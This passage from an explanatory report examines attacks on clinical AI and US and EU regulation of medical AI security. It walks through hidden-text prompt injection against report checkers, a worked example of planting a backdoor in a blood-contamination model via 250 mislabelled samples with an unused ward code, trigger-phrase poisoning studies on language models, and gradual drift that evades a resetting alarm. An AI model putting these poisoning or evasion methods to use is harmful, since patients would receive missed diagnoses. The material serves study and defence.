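Hospitals can also limit what a misled model can do. In the left-right checker from Taiwan described earlier, the language model only lists body parts and sides, and a rule-based program compares them with the doctor's order. The model's list has no place for a verdict, so hidden text could not simply instruct it to report no errors. Hidden text could still make the model list the wrong side, so this design would reduce the risk without removing it. Nobody appears to have tested it against prompt injection.

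Software could also remove text from images before the model receives them. Cropping the edge of a slide would remove many notes, but in the German survey 44.7% of marked slides had marks around areas of tissue, which are harder to erase without losing part of the specimen. In radiology, some of the text is needed. Many X-rays carry an L or R to show the patient's left or right side, and a tool that compares the image with the report can't find a wrong-side error if the software has erased the letter.

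## Can the data a model learns from be poisoned, and would anyone notice?

Poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that it learns something false. It happens earlier than attacks that use altered images or hidden text, which mislead a model already in use. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### A backdoor in a contamination model

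Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on 100,000 labelled blood samples to flag those that contain infusion fluid. Each record includes a code for the ward where staff drew the blood. Someone with access to the records takes 250 contaminated samples, labels them as uncontaminated and gives them a code that no ward uses. The network learns the usual signs of dilution from the other records, but it may also learn to treat any sample with the unused code as uncontaminated, however diluted it is.

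The hospital then tests the network on 10,000 other samples. None has the unused code, so the network scores 97%, the same as it would have without the poisoning. Even if two contaminated samples had the code and the network missed both, its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. Once in use, the network would pass any contaminated sample whose record had the code.

This attacker needs access twice, first to the training records and later to the record of the sample they want to hide. If the trigger occurred naturally, such as an age group, they would need access only once, because the model would fail for those patients without further tampering. But the test data would also include patients in that age group, so the hospital could find the failure by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

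### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

In January 2026, Farhad Abtahi and colleagues claimed in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, whatever the size of its training set. They put the success rate at 60% or more in most cases. They ran no attacks themselves and cited five earlier studies for the claim, three on language models and two on neural networks in general.

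*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that dataset size matters little. A team including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

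The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model received. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) so that it answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

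Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They say more complicated behaviours might require more poisoned data.

The other four studies add less support for a fixed number of poisoned examples. In one, as Souly and colleagues describe it, Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make a language model called T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative. In another, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human ratings used to train language models. Neither study varied the balance of clean and poisoned data to test whether the number or the percentage mattered.

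The two remaining studies, published in 2018 and 2019, are the main support for the figures on images that Abtahi and colleagues report: success rates of 70 to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images, mostly from tests on public collections of everyday pictures. In their table, they also cite the 2018 study for results on vision transformers, a design that researchers introduced only in 2020, and Wan's study for models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the sizes that Souly's team trained. Some of the numbers may come from further references in the paper's supplement, but the citations in the table don't establish them.

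### Whether the number applies to hospital models

None of the experiments in that table used blood test results. Abtahi and colleagues attribute the fixed number to how neural networks learn. A network usually goes through its training data several times and adjusts itself after each batch, so 250 poisoned samples might influence it 750 to 1,250 times. A random forest, the kind of model the Detmold team used to find swapped samples, doesn't learn this way, and these experiments don't show how many false examples it would take to mislead one.

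The choice of trigger probably matters too. An invented phrase never appears in ordinary text, so training on more clean text won't correct what the model has learned about it. The same is true of the unused ward code. But a trigger made from plausible blood values will also occur in some real patients, and their correctly labelled records could weaken the association.

Suppose one contaminated sample in 10,000 naturally has the trigger pattern. If the training set includes 100,000 contaminated samples, about 10 will have the pattern and a correct label, and 250 false examples will outnumber them. With 10 million contaminated samples, there will be about 1,000 correct examples, four for every false one, and the model will probably learn the correct answer. A larger dataset would therefore give some protection against this kind of trigger.

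Many laboratory datasets are small, which makes poisoning easier to find. Zhu's autoverification model learned from 6,382 reports, and 250 false ones would be almost 4% of them. Two specialists could check all 6,382 by hand.

The results are more likely to apply to imaging models, because these are also neural networks. But a pathology foundation model such as Virchow learns from unlabeled image tiles, so a false diagnosis can't enter at that stage. It could enter later, when developers train the aggregator on each specimen's diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues add that poisoned images may create a backdoor even in training without labels, and that the backdoor could persist when a hospital adapts the model.

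In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on it were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on common medical benchmarks. This supports the concern that ordinary tests can miss poisoning. The study isn't evidence about backdoors, though, because the false statements didn't depend on a trigger.

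### Eight scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues apply these findings to eight imagined attacks on hospitals. In one, an insider makes a radiology model miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Others involve operating room schedules, organ transplants and a foundation model that many hospitals buy from one supplier.

These scenarios are projections, and the paper describes no real case. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. None is rated high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

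The detection times are also estimates. They range from 3 to 6 months for the scheduling attack to 3 to 5 years for the transplant attack. Abtahi and colleagues say they come from expert judgement, although their summary of the results lists the radiology attack's 6 to 12 months among "empirical findings". Nobody can measure a typical delay without a set of discovered attacks. The paper's conclusion that poisoning of clinical AI is only a matter of time therefore goes further than its evidence.

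### When a model influences its own training labels

Labels can also become unreliable without an attacker. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a 2026 study in which Day and colleagues found what they called a label feedback loop. A model in clinical use had influenced how people classified new cases. Those classifications became part of the model's retraining data and affected how well the updated version appeared to perform.

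The model was probably one that identifies what kidney stones are made of, since Day and several of the same colleagues had built and deployed it at Mayo Clinic. It interprets a stone's infrared spectrum, the pattern of infrared light the stone absorbs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition* describes how the laboratory first used it to check people's work. Twice a week, software listed the spectra where the model and the technologist disagreed, and another technologist decided which result was right. Over a year, across 81,517 spectra, the laboratory corrected misreported results at nearly eight times the previous year's rate.

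*AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release Improves Quality, Efficiency, Cost-Effectiveness* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a later version of the model that released results automatically. A useful model can therefore make the archive less suitable for training the next one, because fewer of the archive's labels are independent human judgements.

Suppose a model misclassifies 40 of 1,000 samples. Staff review its answers, correct 10 of the errors and accept the other 30, which become the only wrong labels in the archive. If the next version of the model makes the same 40 errors, it will disagree with the archive only 10 times, for an apparent error rate of 1%. A perfect model would disagree 30 times, for an apparent error rate of 3%, so the laboratory would choose the worse model.

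Autoverification can have the same problem. If the software releases a faulty result and nobody questions it, the archive records it as valid. A model retrained on that archive learns to accept such results and may release more of them.

### How the idea of normal can shift

Slow changes are especially hard to notice if a model keeps updating what it treats as normal. In the earlier sodium example, the alarm goes off when the patient average moves more than 1 mmol/L from its baseline. If the analyser reads 0.1 mmol/L higher each week and the baseline is fixed, the average reaches that limit after about ten weeks.

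Now suppose the software resets the baseline every month to the previous month's average. The current average will never be more than about 0.6 mmol/L above the baseline, so the alarm won't go off. After a year, the analyser will be reading about 5 mmol/L too high. Control samples should reveal the fault, because their true concentration doesn't change with the baseline. Someone who could alter many results might copy this pattern by shifting them slightly further before each update.

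A change in supplies can also create false labels. In a discussion published by the College of American Pathologists, Richard Davis described an infant whose blood count showed no neutrophils, a type of white cell. Their absence can indicate leukaemia or bone marrow failure, but the count was normal the next morning. The manufacturer had reformulated a stain, and the analyser's AI had misclassified neutrophils as eosinophils, another type of white cell. A laboratory that used such counts as training labels would pass the error on to its next model.

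### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. In the contamination example, it could show that one account had relabelled 250 samples, all with the same unused code. The hospital could then remove those samples and retrain the model.

To help trace feedback loops, the record should also show which model version was in use and whether staff saw its answer before giving their own. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track patients whose care a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then leave those cases out of retraining or ask someone to review them again.

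These records can't show whether a label was correct when it was entered. An insider whose job is to label samples could enter false labels a few at a time, and each entry would look legitimate.

### A locked test set

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad say that laboratories may need independent, human-reviewed datasets to judge later versions of a model fairly. *A method for rapid machine learning development for data mining with doctor-in-the-loop* describes one example, a test set that never changed, was never used for training and was hidden from the people who labelled the training data. Two medical experts labelled each case independently, and a third decided if they couldn't agree.

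Human labels can be wrong too. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* examined a model used in a national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The model performed much worse there than in the laboratory, but correcting errors in the human labels removed much of the difference. The researchers propose having experts recheck samples of the labels to estimate the overall error rate. The samples should include cases where the model and the first reviewer agreed.

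A locked test set protects well against feedback loops because the model can't influence its labels, but it is a weak defence against backdoors because it probably won't include the trigger. It can become outdated when the laboratory changes an analyser or a reagent, so staff need to add new cases while keeping the old ones for comparison.

### Comparison with other models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which would run several models on the same cases and alert staff to unusual patterns of disagreement. The models could include older versions of the same model and products from other suppliers. A model with a backdoor might give a different answer from the rest when its trigger appeared.

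A backdoor would be easier to notice if the cases it affected were concentrated in one place. Suppose two unpoisoned models normally disagree on 4% of 100,000 scans, or 4,000 cases. A backdoor that changed 20 results would barely change that total. But if all 20 came from a ward with 200 scans, the ward's disagreements would rise from about 8 to 28, which should stand out.

The models must also not share a source of poisoning. An older version helps only if its training predates the poisoning, and products from two suppliers may share a poisoned foundation model. Two versions could also agree on a wrong answer, as might have happened with the reformulated stain.

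MEDLEY is untested as a defence against poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how many false alerts it would raise, how much it would cost to run or how well staff could tell poisoning from ordinary differences between models. A first test could add known backdoors to some models and count how many cases were processed before staff identified the cause.

### Robust aggregation

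In federated learning, each hospital trains the shared model locally and sends its changes to a coordinator. The coordinator usually averages them, which gives a dishonest participant a lot of influence. Suppose nine hospitals want to raise one of the model's weights by 1, and a tenth sends a change of −19. The average is

(9 × 1 − 19) / 10 = −1

One hospital has reversed the direction of the change. Robust aggregation limits the influence of extreme values, for example by using the median, which is still 1 here.

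An attacker can respond by sending less extreme values. If the honest changes range from 0.6 to 1.4, a false value of 0.6 looks ordinary but could still pull the model slightly in the wrong direction in every round of training. The median can also ignore honest changes that a children's hospital might send because its patients are unusual, and the shared model could then work less well for children.

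Abtahi and colleagues list robust aggregation as the primary defence for federated learning, but they also call it inadequate against sophisticated attacks. These positions are consistent if robust aggregation stops crude attacks and other checks deal with the rest, but it wouldn't be safe to rely on robust aggregation alone.

### Does privacy law make poisoning harder to detect?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that patient privacy laws make poisoning harder to detect. In one of their scenarios, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The visits produce genuine-looking records, which hospitals later use to train clinical models. A hospital would have to compare many patients' records to notice the pattern. They say that US and European privacy laws restrict such comparisons, and that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records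 for fear of breaking the rules.

But the same paper says that both the US privacy rules (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allow hospitals to process data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. Hospitals would have to set up formal monitoring and document their reasons, which the paper describes as practical hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. Several of the defences above, such as checking who changed the training labels or testing a new model on a locked dataset, also don't require hospitals to investigate any patient's pattern of visits.

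In federated learning, a coordinator that receives a suspicious update from a hospital can't examine the records behind it. The coordinator could instead ask each hospital to run an agreed check on its own data and return only the totals, but a dishonest hospital could falsify those too.

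## What do regulators require of the maker?

Provenance records and locked test sets protect patients only if someone uses them. The law may require the maker to use them, but that depends first on whether the software is a medical device. Most rules on security and testing don't apply to software that isn't.

### When software is a medical device

In both the United States and the European Union, what regulators require depends mainly on the software's intended purpose, meaning what its maker offers it for. In the US, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify even if it isn't part of a machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for administrative support, for electronic patient records, and for storing, transferring or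 displaying results.

Congress also excluded some software that gives doctors recommendations, as long as the doctors can review the basis for the advice themselves. That exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument, probably because such an analysis is hard to review. A doctor who receives the advice "potassium 6.8, repeat the test" can check the number, but can't recalculate a cancer score that a model produced from 40,000 image tiles.

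The device rules can therefore apply to one tool and not to a similar one. A report checker that only compares the findings with the impression may be excluded from the rules, because a radiologist can reread both passages. A checker that also examines the scan is analysing a medical image, so its maker can't claim this exclusion.

EU law also regulates software based on its medical purpose. Software that examines specimens to provide information about disease falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), and most other medical software, including radiology tools, falls under the Medical Devices Regulation. Software that only stores, sends or searches records is generally not a medical device.

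Internal quality-control tools are harder to classify. The US exclusion for administrative software includes laboratory workflow, which might cover a program that monitors an analyser's moving average. But the exclusion for software that stores or displays laboratory results doesn't cover software that interprets them, as autoverification and wrong blood in tube (WBIT) models arguably do. The statute's wording doesn't settle how these tools are classified, which depends largely on what the maker claims they do.

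### Models that hospitals build for themselves

For decades the FDA mostly chose not to enforce device rules against laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA restored its earlier regulation that September.

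The case was about tests, so it doesn't directly decide the status of software that checks them. Even so, a hospital that builds a model for its own laboratory and doesn't sell it is unlikely to go through FDA review. The laboratory must still satisfy its accreditors and validate the model locally.

The EU has a written exemption. Under Article 5(5) of the IVDR, a hospital can make and use its own diagnostic device without a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The main conditions are:

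- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It has a suitable quality management system, and its laboratory complies with the standard ISO 15189 or national rules.
- It publishes a declaration about the device and reviews experience from its use.
- From the end of 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

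An in-house device must still meet the IVDR's relevant safety and performance requirements, but it isn't subject to the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers from national regulators, explains that medical AI is high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it, which isn't required for in-house devices. These answers aren't legally binding, but the law firm King & Spalding interprets them the same way.

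### US law on connected devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II (moderate risk), and their makers must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI, which many of the report checkers described earlier use.

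The main binding rule on security is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. A maker that applies for authorisation must:

- submit a plan to find and fix weaknesses after the product goes on sale
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
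- supply updates and patches
- list the device's software components, so that users can find out whether a newly discovered weakness affects it

These duties would help against someone who breaks into a scanner or replaces a model file. They would help less against a carefully altered image, which can reach a fully patched device through normal channels. Section 524B doesn't mention poisoned training data or altered inputs, and it sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable assurance".

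### What the FDA advises

The FDA fills in some of the detail through nonbinding guidance, and it issued its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), the agency advises makers to build a threat model and assess controls such as authentication, encryption and event logs, but doesn't mandate specific technical measures.

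Advice on AI itself is in a draft from January 2025. The law firm account Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the threats in the draft:

- data poisoning
- model evasion, such as altered images
- model inversion or stealing, in which an attacker recovers training data or copies the model
- data leakage
- exploitation of overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples
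- manipulation of a model's bias
- performance drift

Hogan Lovells adds that the FDA suggests defences such as adversarial training, checks on inputs and hashes of the training data. A hash would reveal later changes to a label, but not a label that was false from the start.

The FDA seems never to have finalized the draft. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes it as not yet for implementation. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the FDA's B-list, to be published only if resources allowed. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's device chief, Michelle Tarver, still planned to issue it. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026 with no clear sign that she had done so.

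FDA's separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers AI devices. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes to a model and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

These plans let makers correct a failing model sooner, but they also make the makers' own checks more important. Suppose a plan allows retraining every three months on new hospital data, as long as accuracy stays above 95%. A backdoored model could pass that check, so the plan would also need to require provenance records for the new data.

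### What reviewers are asking

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published a report called CR515 in 2025. Hogan Lovells describes it as a guide to threat modelling for machine-learning devices. The report lists 15 types of threat across the life of a model, including poisoning, evasion, changes to a model's output and compromised third-party components. Makers can use it with SW96, an existing AAMI standard that covers security risks in general, to identify threats specific to machine learning and assess how each could harm a patient.

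The firm has noticed a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security since the draft and CR515 appeared. Reviewers ask how companies manage and control data, how they guard against poisoning and who can access personal data. Some questions concern products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The firm describes only its experience with its own clients and gives no counts, so its account doesn't show how often reviewers ask these questions or what they do with a poor answer.

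Still, these questions can give non-binding advice considerable force. A maker may use a different method but must persuade the reviewer that it works. The firm says that applications should include the results of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, in which software sends malformed inputs to see whether the device fails. Neither necessarily tests the model itself. A slide image with a few thousand slightly altered pixels is a valid file, so software could process it without an error and still miss the cancer.

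### EU law on diagnostics and AI

The IVDR sorts devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Makers must show that what a device measures is validly linked to the disease, that the device measures it accurately, and that the results are useful for the intended patients. They must also manage information security and protect software against unauthorised access. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes that neither the IVDR nor the Medical Devices Regulation explicitly addresses risks specific to AI.

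The AI Act is meant to fill that gap. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must make the system resilient to outsiders who try to change its behaviour, with measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, and adversarial examples such as altered images. The provision on pre-trained components matters for pathology tools built on another supplier's foundation model. Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale.

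Software can be high-risk without connecting to a patient. According to the coordination group's answers, a device in IVDR class B, C or D is high-risk if it is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. Non-sterile class A devices are not high-risk, because no notified body reviews them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control from the definition of a safety component, but kept any AI whose failure would endanger health. A monitor that misses drifting potassium results could endanger patients. Yet if it is built into a laboratory analyser and shares the analyser's class, it would probably not be high-risk, because analysers are generally in class A.

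### The dates after the July 2026 changes

The Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force in late July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the Omnibus's publication date as 24 July. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
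| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices and diagnostics |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

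A slide-reading program sold without hardware is still a medical product under the IVDR, so the August 2028 date applies to it. The regulatory affairs society RAPS describes that date as applying to systems "embedded in products" and the December 2027 date as applying to "stand-alone" systems, which can mislead a software company into thinking the earlier date applies.

The duties could also change before they begin. If device law already offers equal protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include robustness and cybersecurity. That would be hard to justify for data poisoning or adversarial examples, since the regulators acknowledge in their own answers that device law doesn't explicitly cover AI risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing also cites a December 2025 Commission proposal to make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act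 to medical devices only to a limited extent.

Under another provision of the Omnibus, AI products that meet the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting those of Article 15. Medical devices probably can't use this provision, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the two medical device regulations.

### A commercial slide reader

Software that searches digital slides for prostate cancer, for example, is a device in both markets because it analyses medical images for diagnosis. In the US, it would probably be in Class II, and its maker could compare it with an authorised product such as Paige Prostate. If the software can connect to the internet, Section 524B would very likely apply, and reviewers might ask about poisoning and evasion.

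The maker would need extensive documentation. Makhlouf, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer*, describe what developers hand over under ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. Their model estimates the share of lung tumour cells that carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. They developed it on 396 cases, using 65% for training, 16% for tuning and 19% for testing.

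The documents have to explain how the developers keep these three groups apart, protect the model during development, record problems with labels and control versions. Such records could help an investigator trace a poisoned label. The documents should also cover risks such as bias and overfitting, but Makhlouf and colleagues don't include deliberate attack among their examples, so a company could complete the paperwork without trying to fool its model.

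In the EU, software for diagnosing cancer is in IVDR class C. A notified body must review it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to it from 2 August 2028. However, a company that lawfully sells the first copy before then can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 15 of the AI Act, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

This exemption may discourage improvements. Redesigning the model to resist altered images could bring the product under the full set of duties, while a more vulnerable version could stay on sale unchanged. The 2030 deadline limits the problem for systems intended for public authorities, but it isn't clear that every public hospital counts as one.

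### A hospital's own WBIT model

A hospital might train a model on its own blood counts and use it to flag possible mix-ups. In the US, it could argue that the model supports laboratory workflow and doesn't diagnose anything. If the hospital didn't apply for authorisation, it wouldn't have to submit the security plan that Section 524B requires.

The result is much the same in the EU. A WBIT model checks whose blood is in the tube, not whether the patient is ill, so it may not be a diagnostic device. If it is one, the hospital can use the in-house exemption, and the model won't be high-risk under the AI Act. So Article 15 doesn't apply in either case.

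That would change if the hospital sold the model or gave it to another hospital. In the EU, transferring it to another legal entity would end the exemption. A hospital group whose members are separate legal entities could therefore lose the exemption by sharing the model among them, even if it charged nothing. In the US, a hospital that sold the model would look much more like a manufacturer, and the FDA might expect an application if it considered the software a device.

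The lighter rules are partly justified because a hospital knows its own samples, can inspect every training record and affects fewer patients than a company with customers in many countries. But the hospital may have nobody with experience of attacking machine-learning models, and no outside reviewer will ask about poisoning.

### Is a test against deliberate attack compulsory?

No US or EU rule specifically requires the maker of either tool to test the model against deliberate attack, and none sets a pass mark.

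| Source | Binding? | Slide reader | Hospital's own WBIT model | What it requires or advises on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Applies if connected | Applies only if the hospital seeks authorisation | Reasonable assurance of security |
| FDA guidance, February 2026 | No | Relevant | Optional | Threat modelling and security controls |
| FDA draft, January 2025 | No | Relevant | Optional | Defences against AI-specific threats |
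| AAMI CR515 | No | Relevant | Optional | Threat modelling for 15 types of threat |
| IVDR | Yes | Applies | Applies in part, if the model is a device | General information security |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from August 2028 | Applies, except to some older products | Doesn't apply | Measures against poisoning and adversarial examples, where appropriate |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring tests with adversarial examples. Under Article 9, makers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and the tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company would struggle to show that its system resists adversarial examples without trying some. But it could choose a weak attack and an easy threshold, or argue that measures against such attacks weren't appropriate for its product. A future technical standard could limit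 these options.

The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, those that pose "systemic risk". These could include the language model used in a report checker. But the model's developer is responsible for the testing, and doesn't have to check whether hidden text in a radiology report would make the model overlook a wrong-side error.

### The case for a mandatory test

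Tests on ordinary data can miss a serious weakness. For example, robustness tokens made Prov-GigaPath easier to attack, but a reviewer who received only its accuracy on unaltered tiles would have approved of them.

The maker is also in the best position to run the test. It has the model, the training data and the engineers, whereas a hospital may have only a program that returns a score. If hospitals each tested the same product, they would repeat one another's work and still learn less than the maker could.

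Makers may avoid voluntary attack tests because a company that pays for them and reports a weakness could lose sales to a rival that didn't test. Requiring all makers to test and report the results would remove that disadvantage and let hospitals compare products. This would be especially useful for tools that share a foundation model, since one altered pattern could affect them all.

### The case against

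If a regulator set a pass mark, whether a model met it would depend heavily on which attack the regulator chose. The transformer that Ghaffari Laleh's team tested could have passed with their weaker attack and failed with their stronger one, and no one knows which better represents a real attacker.

Makers could also train their models to pass the chosen test. Hospitals might then trust a certified model that an attacker could still fool by designing around the defence, as Wang's team did with the pathology filter.

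Defences can have a cost for ordinary patients, too. Suppose a defence lowers the share of cancers that a tool finds on unaltered slides from 96% to 95.4%, but raises it on attacked slides from 40% to 90%. It finds more cancers overall only if the share of cancer slides under attack is greater than

0.6 / (0.6 + 50) = 1.2%

That is about one slide in 84. With no documented attacks on clinical slides, a pass mark that forced makers to adopt this defence would probably cause more missed cancers than it prevented. The calculation would change if one attack could affect thousands of slides at once, or if the defence were a separate detector that left the original model's answers alone.

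Hospitals may also have more urgent problems. The documented attacks on laboratories and blood services targeted computer networks and refrigeration, and defending against altered pixels leaves makers less time to work on passwords or backups.

Industry groups have objected to overlapping rules more generally. MedTech Europe (2026) wanted AI requirements for medical technology to come only through device law, and McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two large trade associations found the FDA's draft guidance partly redundant. These complaints concern duplication and don't show that an attack test would be unhelpful. Few existing rules cover such a test, so it would duplicate less than most new duties.

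Most of the objections apply more strongly to requiring a minimum score than to requiring the test itself. A regulator could require makers to try several kinds of attack, including one designed to get past the product's own defences, and to give the results to reviewers and customers in confidence. With no minimum score to reach, no one would have to accept lower accuracy on ordinary slides. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how well resistance to known attacks predicts resistance to new ones. Regulators could study that by having independent teams attack products that had already passed their makers' tests.

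## What must the hospital check for itself, before and during use?

A maker can test its product thoroughly and still not know how it will perform with a particular hospital's analysers, patients and staff. If the hospital built the model itself, the model may have had no outside check. Laboratory rules and professional guidance cover part of what the hospital needs to check, but the binding rules don't address AI.

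### Accreditation, law and professional advice

In the United States, laboratories that test human samples for health care must follow the CLIA rules (42 CFR Part 493). These rules require procedures that keep each sample correctly identified until the laboratory reports the result. For all but the simplest tests, the laboratory must also check a method's accuracy before using it on patients. The rules also require a system for finding results that look inconsistent with the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other results. An anomaly model could be part of that system, but a laboratory can also comply without one by using delta checks and trained reviewers.

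ISO 15189:2022, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, is binding only where a law, an insurer or a contract requires accreditation. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that its requirements for validation, documentation, traceability and clear responsibilities apply when a laboratory adds a model to its work, although the standard isn't specific to AI. The laboratory must also protect its information systems against tampering, validate changes to them before use and be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

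A working group of the international federation of laboratory medicine (IFCC) issued recommendations in 2023 on how to develop and validate machine-learning models for laboratories. The European federation (EFLM) has a checklist of what studies of such models should report. Both are mainly for people who build models or publish research, but a hospital can turn them into questions for a supplier.

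In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It advises hospitals to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each tool locally and monitor it in use. It also advises them to define stop rules for when to switch a tool off.

| Document | Binding? | Addresses AI? | Most useful part |
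|---|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR Part 493 | Yes, for US laboratories | No | Sample identification and a system for finding inconsistent results |
| ISO 15189:2022 | Only where a law, insurer or contract requires it | No | Validation, control of changes, suspension of automatic release |
| IFCC recommendations | No | Yes | Development and validation of models |
| EFLM checklist | No | Yes | What to look for in a published study |
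| ACR-SIIM practice parameter | No | Yes | Local testing, monitoring and stop rules |

A laboratory could comply with both the US rules and the ISO standard without ever testing its model against a deliberate attack.

### Defining the use and the harm

The first step is to write down what the tool will do and what happens when it is wrong. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad propose judging the risk by the tool's intended use, how much it does on its own, how often it is likely to fail, how serious a failure would be and how easily someone would notice it.

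How much testing a model needs therefore depends on how the hospital uses it. A wrong blood in tube (WBIT) model that produces a weekly list for a quality team can do little direct harm. If the same model automatically cancels suspicious results, a false alert could delay treatment for a bleeding patient.

Staff discover a false alert when they investigate it, but a missed sample swap usually looks like an ordinary result. Routine work won't reveal many misses, so the hospital has to plan how it will look for them.

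### Testing on local data

The hospital then runs the model on its own stored results. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for animal laboratories, where the method is the same. The test data should represent the patients the tool is meant for and come from a different source or period than the training data. The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves.

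Pacholec and colleagues also recommend checking a model's calibration, or whether its scores can be read as probabilities. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 samples that score 0.8 will contain an error.

WBIT models are likely to fail this check if half of their training samples were swaps. Suppose a score of 0.8 was correct on the training data, where it meant odds of four to one that a sample was a swap. In a hospital where one sample in 2,000 is a swap, the odds fall to

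4 × (1 / 1,999) = 0.002

The true probability of a swap in a sample that scores 0.8 is about 0.2%. A sample would have to score about 0.9995 to have an even chance of being swapped. The model may still rank samples well, but staff who read 0.8 as "80% certain" would be badly misled.

### Stress tests with measurement bias

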